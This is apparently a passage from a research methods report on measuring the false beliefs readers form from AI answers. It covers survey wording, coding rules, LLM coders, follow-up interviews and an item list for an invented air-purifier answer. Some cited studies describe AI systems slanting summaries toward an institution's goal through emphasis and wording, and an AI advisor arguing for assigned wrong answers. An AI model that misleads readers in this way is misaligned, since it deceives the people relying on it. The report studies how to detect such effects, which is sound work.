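In their reply, FTC staff (2004) accused Jacoby of contradicting himself. He had also testified that "ab" and "force" could mean several things to consumers, in which case repeating them should not push everyone towards the same answer. Vecellio and colleagues defended the questions as unbiased, pointing out that the interviewers started with an open-ended question, varied the order of the eight statements, told people that some, all or none of them might apply, and offered "don't know or no opinion" as an answer.

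The alleged contradiction does not settle the matter, since a name can have several meanings and still influence people. The control group provides better evidence, because it heard the same questions with the same name in them and was still significantly less likely to say yes to four of the five statements. Repeating the name could have raised agreement in both groups, but it can't easily explain the difference between them. Jacoby's objection is stronger against the figures corrected only with control items, because the name "Ab Force" could make people more likely to agree about muscles without affecting their answers about ulcers.

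The filter question may have been more suggestive than the name. Just before presenting the eight statements, interviewers asked whether the commercial conveyed that the belt "improves users' appearance, fitness, or health". This gave people who had not thought about fitness a reason to do so. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking a broader question, such as whether the commercial suggested any benefit to users, but that would probably screen out fewer inattentive people.

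The Commission rejected Telebrands' objections and ruled that the copy test was probative, or useful as evidence. It found that the test asked appropriate questions in ways that minimised bias, and noted that a copy test can be reasonably reliable without being flawless.

In *Are Closed-Ended Questions Leading Questions?*, Jacoby defends closed-ended questions in general, arguing that a question is leading if it makes one response more likely than another, which can happen with both open-ended and closed-ended questions. The open-ended question "What is your opinion of Justice Ginsberg?" is neutral, but it becomes leading if the interviewer calls her "activist Justice Ginsberg". A closed-ended question about which of five people, if any, currently sits on the Supreme Court is not leading, as long as people can also answer "none of the above" or "don't know". Jacoby contrasts this with a question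 from a lawsuit, which asked whether the makers of the video game Donkey Kong had permission from the people behind the King Kong films. That question named only two products and put them side by side, although people would not see them together in shops.

This defence is consistent with his criticism of the Ab Force test, which was about particular wording, not closed-ended questions in general. It applies less well to true/false items, because many people agree with both a statement and its opposite, even when they have a "don't know" option. The format itself can therefore make one response more likely. A question that is neutral by Jacoby's standard, such as whether the purifier trial measured asthma attacks, particles, both or neither, can also give readers a new idea.

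### Legal standards and scientific ones

FTC staff brought the case against Telebrands, an administrative judge at the agency heard it first, and the agency's commissioners decided the appeal. The commissioners concluded from the advertisements alone that Telebrands had made the disputed claims, and treated the copy test as confirmation. The ruling therefore shows that the test met a legal standard, but it isn't independent evidence that the percentages were accurate.

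The Commission held that free-text answers need no control, which would be a poor rule for research. It cited the 22.3% as evidence that a significant number of people took away the claims, but the rate in the control group was more than half as high. For Aspercreme, leaving out the control would have made little difference, because only 1% of the comparison group mentioned aspirin. Researchers can't know in advance whether the rate in the control group will be high or low.

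The Commission also ruled that differences of 10.5 to 17.3 points were large enough, citing earlier cases in which courts had accepted about 10%. This threshold is a judgment about how many misled consumers the law should tolerate. Whether the difference is real must be judged separately, from the number of people in the study and the quality of the control. Someone testing an AI system's medical answers might reasonably worry about a much smaller share, such as 2% of readers concluding that an air purifier can replace an inhaler.

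Telebrands' main complaint, in its *Respondents' Appeal Brief*, was that the test had not controlled for what people already believed about such belts. The Commission replied that the imperfect control commercial had, if anything, made the differences smaller and so helped the company. This argument is statistically sound as long as the control commercial conveyed some of the same claims and the questions affected both groups equally.

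The FTC also replied that a company that exploits an existing false belief can be liable even if it did not create that belief. The advertisements had reminded viewers of other companies' commercials for similar belts, and the FTC said in its announcement that "it makes little sense to remove the influence of those other ads". A researcher measuring the effect of an AI answer still has to subtract existing false beliefs. But those that remain after reading also matter, because someone who already thought that the purifier would prevent asthma attacks may still buy it for that reason if nothing in the answer corrects this.

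## Follow-up questions and the coding of free answers

Researchers turn free-text answers to open-ended questions into counts by coding them, which means sorting them into categories by written rules. The choice of rules can change the result even if the answers stay the same.

### Two rules for the same replies

In the earlier purifier example, 400 of the 1,000 people who saw the answer believe that the trial found fewer asthma attacks, and 100 of those 400 write this. Suppose another 150 people write "it's good for asthma". Of these, 60 hold the false belief and 90 only think that cleaner air ought to help. Of the 1,000 people in the control group, who read the sealed-chamber version, 25 state the false belief and 150 write "it's good for asthma", 15 of whom hold the false belief.

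A strict rule counts only replies which say that the trial found fewer attacks. A lenient rule also counts "it's good for asthma".

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Counted among those who saw the answer | 10% | 25% |
| Counted in the control group | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Difference | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Believers found, out of 400 who saw the answer | 100 | 160 |
| Others counted by mistake, out of 600 who saw the answer | 0 | 90 |

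The lenient rule makes the belief look two and a half times as common, but the difference between the groups stays the same. In this example, 15% of believers and 15% of everyone else write the vague reply, so counting it adds chance variation without helping to tell them apart. With 400 people per group, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error under the lenient rule, compared with 4.4 under the strict rule.

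Even if believers wrote the vague reply twice as often as other people, the lenient rule would not give stronger evidence. The difference would grow to 12 points, but that is only about 4.0 times its standard error. A sensible compromise is to give vague replies their own category and report the result both with and without them. Researchers should also fix the rules before they know which group each reply came from, or they could pick the rule that gives the result they expected.

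### What agreement between coders shows

Researchers usually check whether a rule is clear by having two people apply it independently to the same replies. Their percentage agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. If each coder put a random 10% of replies in the category, they would still agree on 82% of replies, mostly ones that neither had put in the category.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance, then

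κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders each put 100 of 1,000 replies in the category, and 80 of those replies are the same. They agree on those 80 and on the 880 that both left out, or 96% of the replies. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78.

High agreement shows that coders can apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be a poor measure of belief. Two coders could reach a kappa of 1 with the lenient rule, since they can easily tell whether a reply calls the purifier good for asthma. They would still wrongly count 90 people as holding the false belief and miss 240 who do hold it. Coders could also agree easily when using the strict rule in the fire experiments and still miss some believers.

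Trying to increase kappa can make the measure worse. If coders had to judge whether a writer thinks the trial measured asthma, their codes would be closer to what the researcher wants to know, but they would disagree more often.

### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of replies quickly. Chausson and Ross (2026) tested a related task in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 list the main claims in tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup. Chausson did the same by hand for 720 of the tweets, following the same instructions.

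For the election tweets, 190 of the 338 claims on the human list (56%) had at least a partial match on the model's list, and 29% had an exact match. For the World Cup tweets, 132 of 209 (63%) had at least a partial match. Some of the mismatch may reflect one person's way of listing claims. A second annotator accepted nearly all of the human claims in a subset of the tweets, but that doesn't show that another expert would have written the same list.

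The model was better at avoiding wrong claims than at finding all the right ones. When it linked a claim to a particular tweet, Chausson judged the link correct 88% of the time for the election and 87% for the World Cup. The two annotators' kappa on these judgments was 0.75, so even people sometimes disagreed about what a tweet claimed.

Most of the model's errors were what Chausson and Ross call extrapolation, in which the model recorded a premise or consequence the writer had not expressed. For example, it recorded "FIFA is corrupt" from a tweet that only blamed FIFA, football's governing body, for "enabling situations like this".

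This kind of error is especially harmful in a study of implied claims. Suppose a reader writes, "Particles can trigger asthma attacks, and it removed 80% of them in a trial." Both claims are true, but a model that extrapolates might code the reply as "the trial found fewer asthma attacks", which is the inference the researcher wants to detect in readers. The data would then include a false belief that the reader didn't hold. Extrapolation is useful for predicting what readers might infer before anyone has replied, but a coder has to record what people wrote.

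A control group may not remove the error either. Readers of the original answer will write about "a trial", and the model is more likely to extrapolate from that than from the control group's descriptions of a sealed chamber. If nobody held the false belief but the model recorded it for 5% of the first group and 1% of the second, the answer would appear to have misled 4% of its readers.

The rate of extrapolation in the tweets may not carry over to replies about AI answers. Chausson and Ross told the model to record the general judgment behind an event instead of the event itself, which probably made it more likely to go beyond the text. They also gave it 30 tweets at a time, grouped by topic and community. For the election, grouping raised the share of human claims the model matched from 48% to 56% but slightly lowered its accuracy. They suspect that the extra context led to more extrapolation.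 Having the model code each reply about a purifier separately, without seeing the AI answer, and quote the words that support each code may therefore be safer.

Running a model several times catches only some errors. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, had GPT-4o code each interview five times and counted a theme as present if it appeared in at least three runs. This reduces random mistakes, but if the model tends to misread "it's good for asthma" as a claim about the trial, most runs will make the same mistake.

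### Asking people to confirm the code

Respondents should know best what their replies meant, so a researcher could ask them to check how the replies were coded. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested this in July 2024 with a chatbot based on GPT-3. They randomly assigned about 1,800 US adults to three versions of a survey on topics such as the economy, news sources and jobs. In one version, the chatbot chose a category for each open-ended reply and asked the respondent whether it had understood correctly.

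Respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the chatbot's codes, depending on the question. Human coders who checked a sample of 100 replies per question agreed with only 61% to 91%. When people explained their view of the economy, they confirmed 96% of the codes, but the human coders agreed with 67%.

Some of the gap could exist because people knew what they had meant and the coders didn't. But people chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of replies, a difference Barari and colleagues see as a sign of acquiescence. The chatbot was much weaker than current models, so its coding accuracy is out of date, but a better model wouldn't stop people from agreeing too easily.

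In the purifier example, "Did you mean that the trial found fewer asthma attacks?" would in effect be a true/false item. A reader who had meant only that clean air helps might well say yes.

### Correcting automated counts with hand coding

A more reliable check is to have people code a random sample of the replies by hand and use the sample to correct the model's count:

corrected share = model's share of all replies + (human share − model's share) in the sample

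Suppose a model finds the false belief in 14.5% of 1,000 replies. In a random sample of 200 of these replies, the model finds 29 cases and human coders find 20. The model wrongly included 11 and missed 2, so its share in the sample is 4.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this error from the model's share for all 1,000 replies gives a corrected share of 10%.

Egami and colleagues developed a more general version of this idea, called design-based supervised learning, which also works for comparisons and regressions. Chausson and Ross cite it when they warn that coding errors carry over into any analysis based on the counts. The hand-coded sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If people hand-code only the replies that look difficult, the model's errors in the sample won't represent its errors in the other replies.

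Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method always measures errors in the replies the researcher wants to count. But each group needs its own sample, because a model may extrapolate more from one group's replies than from the other's.

In the example, having the model code the other 800 replies improves the estimate only about as much as hand-coding 60 more would. The corrected share has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 hand-coded replies alone. A more accurate model would help more, and even this one could be very useful for finding rare replies that a person should read.

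The correction also only adjusts the model's count to match the human coders' count. If the coders' rule misses three quarters of the people who hold the belief, the corrected count will miss them too.

### How much more people say to an AI interviewer

A follow-up question might show what the person who wrote "it's good for asthma" meant, which no coding rule can do. AI interviewers can now ask a follow-up question that fits each reply.

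Deng and colleagues randomly assigned homeowners to a spoken interview with an AI or to fixed spoken questions without follow-ups. The 139 people in the AI interviews said 952 words on average, compared with 609 for the 154 people who got fixed questions. The AI interviews also covered more of the researchers' themes on three of the four topics. But the researchers had given the AI these themes as goals, so the result partly reflects the AI working through its list. An AI interviewer given a list of suspected false beliefs could easily suggest them to the people it interviews.

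The number of different customer needs mentioned is better evidence, because nobody had listed these in advance. In samples of 24 interviews, the AI interviews produced an average of 111.5 different needs, and the fixed questions produced 75.9. A language model extracted the needs from the transcripts, so the exact numbers also depend on its coding.

Deng and colleagues also had a language model use each person's interview and background to predict how they would later rate advertisements. People said more in the AI interviews than in answer to the fixed questions, but predictions from the AI interviews were no more accurate.

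Other experiments suggest that the amount of text depends heavily on the set-up:

- *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI and human interviewers in written chats that lasted about 28 minutes. The AI interviews produced roughly 48% more material per minute, mainly because the AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans asked 14. The researchers' limit on follow-ups partly determined the AI's number.
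- In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who spoke to an AI interviewer used about twice as many words as those who typed.
- According to the trade publication Research Live, people wrote about 131 words with AI follow-ups and 94 with fixed follow-ups. Much of the benefit over a survey without follow-ups may therefore come from asking any follow-up at all.

For coding, more specific replies matter more than longer ones. In a second version of their survey, Barari and colleagues had the chatbot ask people to elaborate on or clarify their replies, at most once per question. The replies became much more specific and contained more explanations. The added words resembled what other people had written, and the researchers suspect that these additions did not systematically introduce new ideas. Such follow-up questions might clarify what a reader meant by "good for asthma" without revealing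 that the reader also thinks doctors recommend the purifier.

The follow-ups had small drawbacks. The average interview took six minutes instead of three, and an extra 2% to 3% of people dropped out around the first question. Those who stayed were slightly less satisfied.

### When a follow-up becomes a cue

A follow-up can also create the belief it seems to uncover. These are some possible replies to a reader who has written "it's good for asthma":

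| Follow-up question | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "Anything else?" | No new content, but a hint that the reader should say more |
| "Can you say more about that?" | No new content, but pressure to be specific |
| "What in the answer made you think so?" | The idea that the answer contained a reason |
| "What did the trial find about asthma?" | The idea that the trial measured asthma |
| "Did the trial find fewer asthma attacks?" | The whole belief |

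Answering the third question might lead a reader to connect the trial with asthma for the first time, because the trial is the most obvious reason to give. In interviews about meaning in life described by LSE (2025), the London School of Economics, people wrote 142% more words than in open text fields, and some felt the AI had helped them express their thoughts better. That is useful for exploring a complicated subject, but it makes it harder to tell what someone thought before the conversation.

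Even "Anything else?" isn't completely neutral when repeated, because people may start listing possibilities to satisfy the interviewer. Similarly, people pressed to recall more words mostly add wrong ones. None of these experiments tested at what point this starts to happen with beliefs about an AI answer.

An AI interviewer's questions also depend on the replies, which is a problem when comparing groups. Readers of the original purifier answer will mention the trial more often than the control group, so the AI will ask them about it more often. Some of the difference between the groups could then come from the interview. To limit this, researchers can give the AI a short list of permitted follow-ups that add no new content, and code the first reply separately from later ones. They should also save the questions, so that coders can see whether the reader or the interviewer first connected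 the trial with asthma.

Each follow-up should probably appear only after the reader has submitted the previous reply, so that it can't influence that reply. Some participants may quit as a result. Neuert and Lenzner (2023) tested three layouts in *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing*. When each follow-up was on its own page, people on mobile devices were more likely to quit than people on computers. Overall, none of the layouts was clearly best.

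### Rating a belief in one's own words

A hybrid method lets people choose the belief and then rate it on a fixed scale. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this method to study why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 US adults in total, participants described a theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model restated the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Most then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it and rated the same sentence again.

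In the second experiment, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after this conversation. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked with the AI about something unrelated. The method can therefore detect changes in belief even though each person rates a different statement.

It also avoids two weaknesses of the other methods. Researchers don't have to guess the belief in advance, and coders don't have to judge how strongly someone holds it. The ratings also give a rough estimate of how often people describe a belief they don't hold. In the first experiment, 96 of the 1,499 people whose replies a model had classified as expressing a conspiracy belief (6%) then rated the restatement below 50. In the second, 126 of 1,167 (11%) did. Some of these cases may come from bad restatements or wrong classifications, but a coder who relied on the text alone would have counted all of them as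 believers.

The model's restatement of the participant's belief is the weak point of this method. Costello and colleagues told the model to describe the belief in a way the participant would agree with, without judging it or focusing on the evidence. In the first experiment's standard procedure, 5.6% of participants said the summary was inaccurate. The true error rate may be higher, since people readily confirm wrong codes.

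Costello and colleagues also checked whether the procedure affected the results. Leaving people's specific evidence out of the restatement made no clear difference to how far their ratings fell, and neither did having them rate the belief before they explained their evidence. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the average fall. People also already held these beliefs, mostly with high confidence. Asking about a belief that someone has just formed from a purifier answer could change it much more easily.

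### Adapting the method to beliefs an answer creates

Participants in *Just the Facts* already held their beliefs, so they could rate them before and after the conversation. People have no belief about the trial before they read the purifier answer, so the researcher can ask for it only afterwards and has no earlier rating to compare it with.

A control group can replace the first rating only if both groups rate the same statements. If one reader rates "The trial found fewer asthma attacks" at 80 and someone in the control group rates "The purifier removes fine particles" at 95, the difference between the ratings doesn't show whether the answer misled anyone.

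One solution is to use two sets of readers. Readers in the first set write what they took away, and a model restates each belief in one sentence. The researcher then removes duplicates, checks which statements are false, and has new readers of both versions of the answer rate them, along with control items. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a platform with a similar step, in which participants answer an open-ended question and an AI follow-up, then rate other people's responses. But the statements the new readers rate are closed-ended items, so they can still produce false agreement.

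The restatements would also need stricter rules. In the first conspiracy experiment, they averaged 32 words, or 22 when the model used only the person's first reply. A sentence that long can easily contain several claims. A reader might give a high rating to "The purifier removed 80% of particles in a trial and reduces asthma attacks" because the first half is true. Each statement should therefore contain one claim and be no more specific than the original reply. "It's good for asthma" should become "The purifier is good for asthma", even though that makes a poor test statement. If the model turned it into a claim about the trial, the statement would be easy to check, but the reader would never have made that claim.

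Researchers who want to know how common a false belief is would also have to keep participants who give their statement a low rating. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who rated their statement below 50, which made sense for a study of how to change existing beliefs. In a study of the false beliefs left by AI answers, low ratings help researchers separate readers who believe a claim from those who only mention it.

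## Finding the claims to test from readers, texts and known facts

Researchers can look for candidate claims for true/false items in what readers write, the wording of the answer, and the facts behind it. For the purifier, the item about doctors would probably come from a reader's reply, the item about fewer asthma attacks from the placement of the two sentences next to each other, and the item about ordinary homes from the trial report.

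### Turning readers' replies into items

The method described in the previous section uses two sets of readers. First, in a pilot, a small group writes down what they took away from the AI answer. The false claims in their replies then become true/false items for new readers.

In a pilot, researchers can use questions that would spoil a measurement. They can press people for more, ask them what they would tell a friend, or even ask them what the trial found about asthma. If such a question creates a belief, the only harm is usually one unnecessary item, since testing new readers and a control group will later show whether the answer itself conveys the claim.

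The researcher needs new readers because chance inflates the counts of the claims mentioned most often in a pilot. Suppose 5% of readers mention each of 20 false claims. In a pilot of 60 people, there is about an 81% chance that six or more mention the same claim, which would make it look at least twice as common as it is.

Risk researchers have long worked this way. In their 2002 book *Risk Communication*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe a mental-models method for finding out what people misunderstand about a hazard. Experts first map out what determines the risk. Interviewers then ask people very general questions, such as what they know about radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. The researchers put beliefs that conflict with the experts' map into a questionnaire for a larger sample. One such belief was that radon contaminates a house permanently. Radon decays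 quickly, and homeowners can lower its level with better ventilation. An expert might never think to ask about this belief, although someone who holds it has little reason to check their home for radon.

David Treagust's 1988 method for diagnosing misconceptions in science asks students to choose an answer and then a reason for it. The wrong reasons on the list come from explanations that other students gave in interviews or in writing. This type of item could help with the ambiguous reply "it's good for asthma". Readers who agree that the purifier is good for asthma could choose among reasons from the pilot: the trial found fewer attacks, doctors recommend it, or cleaner air generally helps. The list should also include "another reason" and "don't know". The list will still suggest reasons to some people who had none, so this question should come after the free-text ones.

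### How many pilot readers to ask

If a share m of readers mention a claim, the chance that it comes up at least once among n readers is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Share who mention the claim | Chance with 30 readers | Chance with 60 readers | Readers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 299 |

*Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey in Palestine, used the same formula to set its pilot at 59 people, which gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of participants. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* suggests at least 30 people for a preliminary survey. A sample of 30 is enough to find common problems, but more often than not it would miss a claim that 2% of people mention.

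These are the shares of readers who mention a claim, and many more may believe it. If a believer has a 0.25 probability of mentioning the claim, as in the earlier example, then 20% of readers believe a claim that 5% mention. If only 5% believe it, about 1.3% will mention it, and the pilot needs 239 readers for a 95% chance of finding it. If 20% believe it but take it so much for granted that only one believer in 20 mentions it, the pilot needs 299 readers for the same chance.

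A pilot study is less likely to uncover every false claim than any particular one. If ten false claims are each mentioned by 5% of readers, and the mentions are independent, a pilot with 60 readers will uncover all ten about 62% of the time, compared with about 9% for a pilot with 30.

### Estimating how much the pilot missed

The number of false claims that readers mention only once or twice gives a rough idea of how many they never mention. Suppose 60 readers make 100 mentions of 30 different false claims, with 14 claims mentioned once, seven twice, and nine more often.

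Building on an idea of Alan Turing's, I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of a new claim. It divides the number of claims mentioned only once by the total number of mentions, here 14 / 100, or 14%. The existing list therefore covers roughly 86% of what similar readers would mention.

The statistician Anne Chao's formula estimates how many claims are missing:

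missing claims ≥ (claims mentioned once)² / (2 × claims mentioned twice)

Here the formula gives 14² / (2 × 7), or 14 missing claims, so there are probably at least 44 claims in total. This would be the expected number of missing claims if all claims were equally likely to come up. When some are less likely to come up than others, more are missed, so the result is a lower bound.

This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 10 claims because the counts are so small. It also depends on how researchers code the replies. If a coder decides that two of the claims mentioned once are the same claim, there are 29 claims, of which 12 came up once and eight twice, and the estimated total drops from 44 to 38.

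Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, applied several such estimates to 28 sets of lists from 1,147 interviews in which people had to name everything they could think of on a topic. The lists were nearly complete on some topics, such as fruits, where 33 people named 62 of an estimated 73. Others were far from complete. In one set, 99 people named 453 of an estimated 1,213 scary things. Weller and colleagues found no good way to tell in advance how large a topic would be, and many items came from only one or two people.

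Researchers often stop interviewing when they hear little that is new. Weller and colleagues set this point at less than one new item per additional person, and estimated that reaching it took a median of 75 people. When they cut each person's list to at most three items, the median fell to 16, but the shorter lists contained far fewer distinct items. Short replies can therefore make a pilot look complete too early. In the example with 30 claims, another reader would add only about 0.23 new claims on average (14 / 60), even though at least 14 are probably still missing.

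Weller and colleagues recommend aiming for the most widely shared ideas instead, and getting more ideas from each person. They counted an idea as widely shared if at least 20% of the first 20 people mentioned it. With full lists, the first ten interviews typically captured at least 95% of these ideas, compared with 53% when each person gave no more than three. The high figure is largely a result of how the test was set up, because if four of 20 people mention an idea, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is among the first ten. The drop to 53% is more informative, because replies to a take-away question are usually short.

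### Beliefs that nobody voices

Neither formula identifies the missing claims. Both estimate only the number of claims that readers might have mentioned but happened not to. A belief that every reader takes for granted and nobody would think to mention does not affect the counts.

A list of claims can cover most of the mentions and still miss many of the false beliefs. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of all false beliefs are easily mentioned, with a mention probability of 0.45, and the other half are taken for granted, with a probability of 0.05. The first half then produces 90% of the mentions. A list that includes 95% of the first half and 5% of the second would cover 86% of the mentions but only 50% of the beliefs. More pilot readers would help find beliefs in the second half but not beliefs that nobody voices, so researchers also need candidates that don't depend on what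 readers say.

### What the wording suggests

In *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, Harris describes several kinds of wording that can imply a claim without stating it. Researchers can look for the same patterns in an AI answer. The advertising examples in this table are his. The purifier sentences are invented, except the last, which is from the original answer.

| Wording | Advertising example | In an answer about a purifier | Claim to test |
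|---|---|---|---|
| A weak verb or hedge | A toothpaste that "fights cavities" | "It fights asthma triggers" | It prevents asthma attacks |
| A comparison with nothing | A detergent that makes clothes "cleaner" | "You will breathe cleaner air" | The air is cleaner than with other purifiers |
| Two instructions side by side | "Don't catch colds this winter. Take our pills." | "Avoid attacks at night. Run it in your bedroom." | Running it at night prevents attacks |
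| An incomplete statistic | 75% of doctors recommend a brand, but nobody says how many doctors there were | "In a trial, this purifier removed 80% of fine particles" | It would remove 80% at home |

In experiments published in 1977, Harris wrote two versions of 24 short advertisements for invented products. One version stated a claim and the other only implied it. For example, one said that taking "Eradicold Pills" would get people through a whole winter without colds, while the other told people to get through the winter without colds and to take the pills. Students heard 12 advertisements of each kind and rated 48 sentences from 1 (false) to 5 (true). Half of the sentences expressed claims the advertisements had stated or implied, and the other half were control sentences that were either false or impossible to judge from the advertisement.

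Students often rated implied claims as if the advertisement had stated them. Harris, Trusty and colleagues (1989), in *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims*, later found the same mistake on a multiple-choice test. People seldom made the opposite mistake of taking a stated claim for an implied one.

The version that states the claim would also be useful in tests of AI answers, because researchers could use it to estimate the detection probability, s. A third group could read that people in the trial who used the purifier had fewer asthma attacks. If everyone in the group believed this, their rate of agreement with the item would equal s. Some won't believe it, which normally lowers the rate, so the rate is a lower bound on s, apart from chance variation. Researchers would have to tell these participants afterwards that the statement was false.

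### Statements that do and don't follow

Another way to generate items is to vary their logical relation to the text. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) describes an experiment that Preston and Scharbach ran with college students and full-page magazine advertisements. Each advertisement came with five statements. One repeated something in the advertisement, one contradicted the advertisement, one followed from it logically, one seemed to follow but didn't, and one was logically unrelated to it. Students judged whether each statement accurately reported what the advertisement said or implied.

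63% of the time, participants accepted statements that seemed to follow but did not. For example, an advertisement for Bayer aspirin said that doctors recommend rest, fluids and aspirin for colds and flu. The test statement replaced "aspirin" with "Bayer aspirin", and 87% accepted it. An AI answer that cites evidence for a type of product and then names one brand could easily lead to the same error.

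The type of text also mattered. When the same messages appeared as news stories, business memos or personal letters, people accepted the invalid statements 49% to 54% of the time. Preston and Richards suggest that people expect advertisements to say good things about a product. This experiment doesn't show what readers expect from AI answers, but someone who asks whether a purifier would help with asthma may assume that any trial the reply cites tested exactly that.

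Preston and Richards also report that people made 65% of the possible errors that would help the advertiser, but only 20% of those that would hurt it. This difference may come from how difficult the statements were, because all the invalid inferences were favourable, while the unfavourable errors mostly involved misjudging something the advertisement had plainly said or that followed from it. A list of claims to test for an AI answer should therefore include unfavourable false beliefs as well as favourable ones. For example, readers might think a safe medicine is dangerous because the answer mentioned a rare side effect first.

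They distinguish misunderstandings that a writer could remove by editing from those that would remain even with the clearest wording, which helps in choosing among candidate claims. For each implied claim, a researcher could write an edit that should remove it and use the edited answer as the control. A difference between the groups would then show that the edit works.

### When judges disagree about what is misleading

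Different people may find different implied claims in the same text. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI advisor that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Two raters then coded 140 of the conversations. They agreed fairly well on which conversations contained false statements (kappa 0.76) but poorly on which contained misleading ones (kappa 0.36). If each rater had marked 37% of the conversations as misleading, the rate for AI advisors in the full data, a kappa of 0.36 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of conversations, compared with 53% expected by chance.

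The raters judged whole conversations, and "misleading" included omissions and misapplied principles. Only 1.4% of all 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Judges might agree more, or less, about one short answer in which every sentence is true. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a single judge.

Disagreement between judges is less of a problem for building a list than for coding, because researchers can keep every candidate that any judge suggests. They can also use the overlap between judges to estimate roughly how many claims were missed. Suppose one judge finds 12 implied claims in an answer and another finds 10, with four in common. Together they have found 18. If they had searched independently and all claims were equally easy to find, the total would be about 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. This is probably too low, since both judges will notice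 the obvious claims. Weller and colleagues got much lower estimates from this calculation, using pairs of lists, than from their other methods.

Claims that judges find in the wording need to be tested on readers, but the test itself can mislead. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that people with little interest in an advertisement may complete an implied claim only when a researcher asks about it, which makes it look as if the advertisement had deceived them. But inconspicuous qualifications deceived only these people, because noticing a qualification takes careful reading. The pilot for the purifier should therefore include both people with asthma, who may draw more conclusions from the word "trial", and people with little interest in the subject, who may overlook a note about a sealed chamber.

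### What the answer left out or softened

Researchers who have the relevant facts can check whether the answer states, softens or omits each one. For each omitted fact, they then have to ask what a reader would assume instead. Readers who don't learn that the trial took place in a sealed chamber may well assume it took place in homes. If the answer doesn't give the price of replacement filters, many readers will have no belief about the price, so there is no false belief to test for.

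Missing facts are the easiest to spot, but JANUS, the earlier study of slanted AI summaries, suggests that a list of claims based only on missing facts can leave out a great deal. Giannouris and colleagues found that all six facts from the scenario appeared in 96.8% of the neutral summaries and 92.9% of those written with an institution's goal. Someone looking only for missing facts would therefore find nothing to test in about 93% of the goal-driven summaries.

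The wording changed much more. A language model scored each fact in a summary 1 if the sentence presented it in a way that favoured the goal, −1 if the sentence did the opposite and 0 if it was neutral. The goal raised the average score by 0.20, equivalent to one fact in five moving up by one point. The shift of favourable facts towards the beginning remained statistically significant for 11 of the 12 configurations when Giannouris and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both summaries included all six facts.

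The summary that called a yearly maximum "just $8,900" is a good example, because it also left out none of the facts. It offers at least three possible items:

- The summary says that the maximum caps "your family's total cost for the year". But the plan doesn't cover most care outside its network, so a family could pay more. "The family can't spend more than $8,900 a year on health care" is therefore a good false item.
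- It says that the limits on care outside the network keep premiums low. None of the six facts mentions premiums, so nobody can say whether this is false.
- The word "just" suggests that $8,900 is a small amount. That is an opinion, so a true/false item would not work. Researchers could ask people to rate the cost from low to high, and compare their ratings with those of people who saw the neutral summary.

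Some of the influence may not involve a false belief. In 80% of their judgments on the pairs with the largest shifts, the two annotators thought the goal-driven summary was more likely to make someone act as the institution wanted, but they found it more misleading in only 56%. Testing readers on a list of false claims will not detect a summary that influences them by emphasis alone.

JANUS scores texts and does not measure beliefs. Its appendices include human checks of the automated scores and the annotators' comparison of summaries, but no test of what readers believed afterwards. It can help researchers choose which sentences to write items about, but it can't show how many people those sentences mislead.

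The low omission rate may also not hold for ordinary AI answers. The models had to summarise six short facts already selected for them, so a missing fact would have been easy to notice. An AI system answering a question about asthma has to choose from everything it could say about purifiers, and the invented answer misleads mainly because of what it leaves out. Researchers should therefore look for both omissions and softened facts.

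### An item list for the air purifier answer

The list below contains candidate claims from the pilot, the wording and the facts, along with true statements and control items. Language models could propose more candidates. The correct responses rely on the facts stipulated for the example. They also assume that the trial didn't test electricity use or filter life and that the purifier has no five-year guarantee.

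| Statement | Reason for including it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles can trigger asthma attacks | The answer states it | True |
| The purifier removed more than half of the fine particles in a trial | It follows from the 80% | True |
| Some fine particles were left in the air in the trial | It follows from the 80% | True |
| The purifier removed all of the fine particles in the trial | The answer contradicts it | False |
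| The trial measured asthma attacks | The wording suggests it | False |
| People who used the purifier in the trial had fewer asthma attacks | The wording suggests it | False |
| The trial took place in people's homes | The answer omits the sealed chamber | False |
| The purifier would remove about 80% of fine particles in an ordinary home | The answer omits the result for homes | False |
| Doctors recommend this purifier | A pilot reader wrote it | False |
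| The purifier can replace an asthma inhaler | A pilot reader wrote it | False |
| The trial found that the purifier uses little electricity | Control item | False |
| The trial tested how long the filter lasts | Control item | False |
| The purifier comes with a five-year guarantee | Control item | False |

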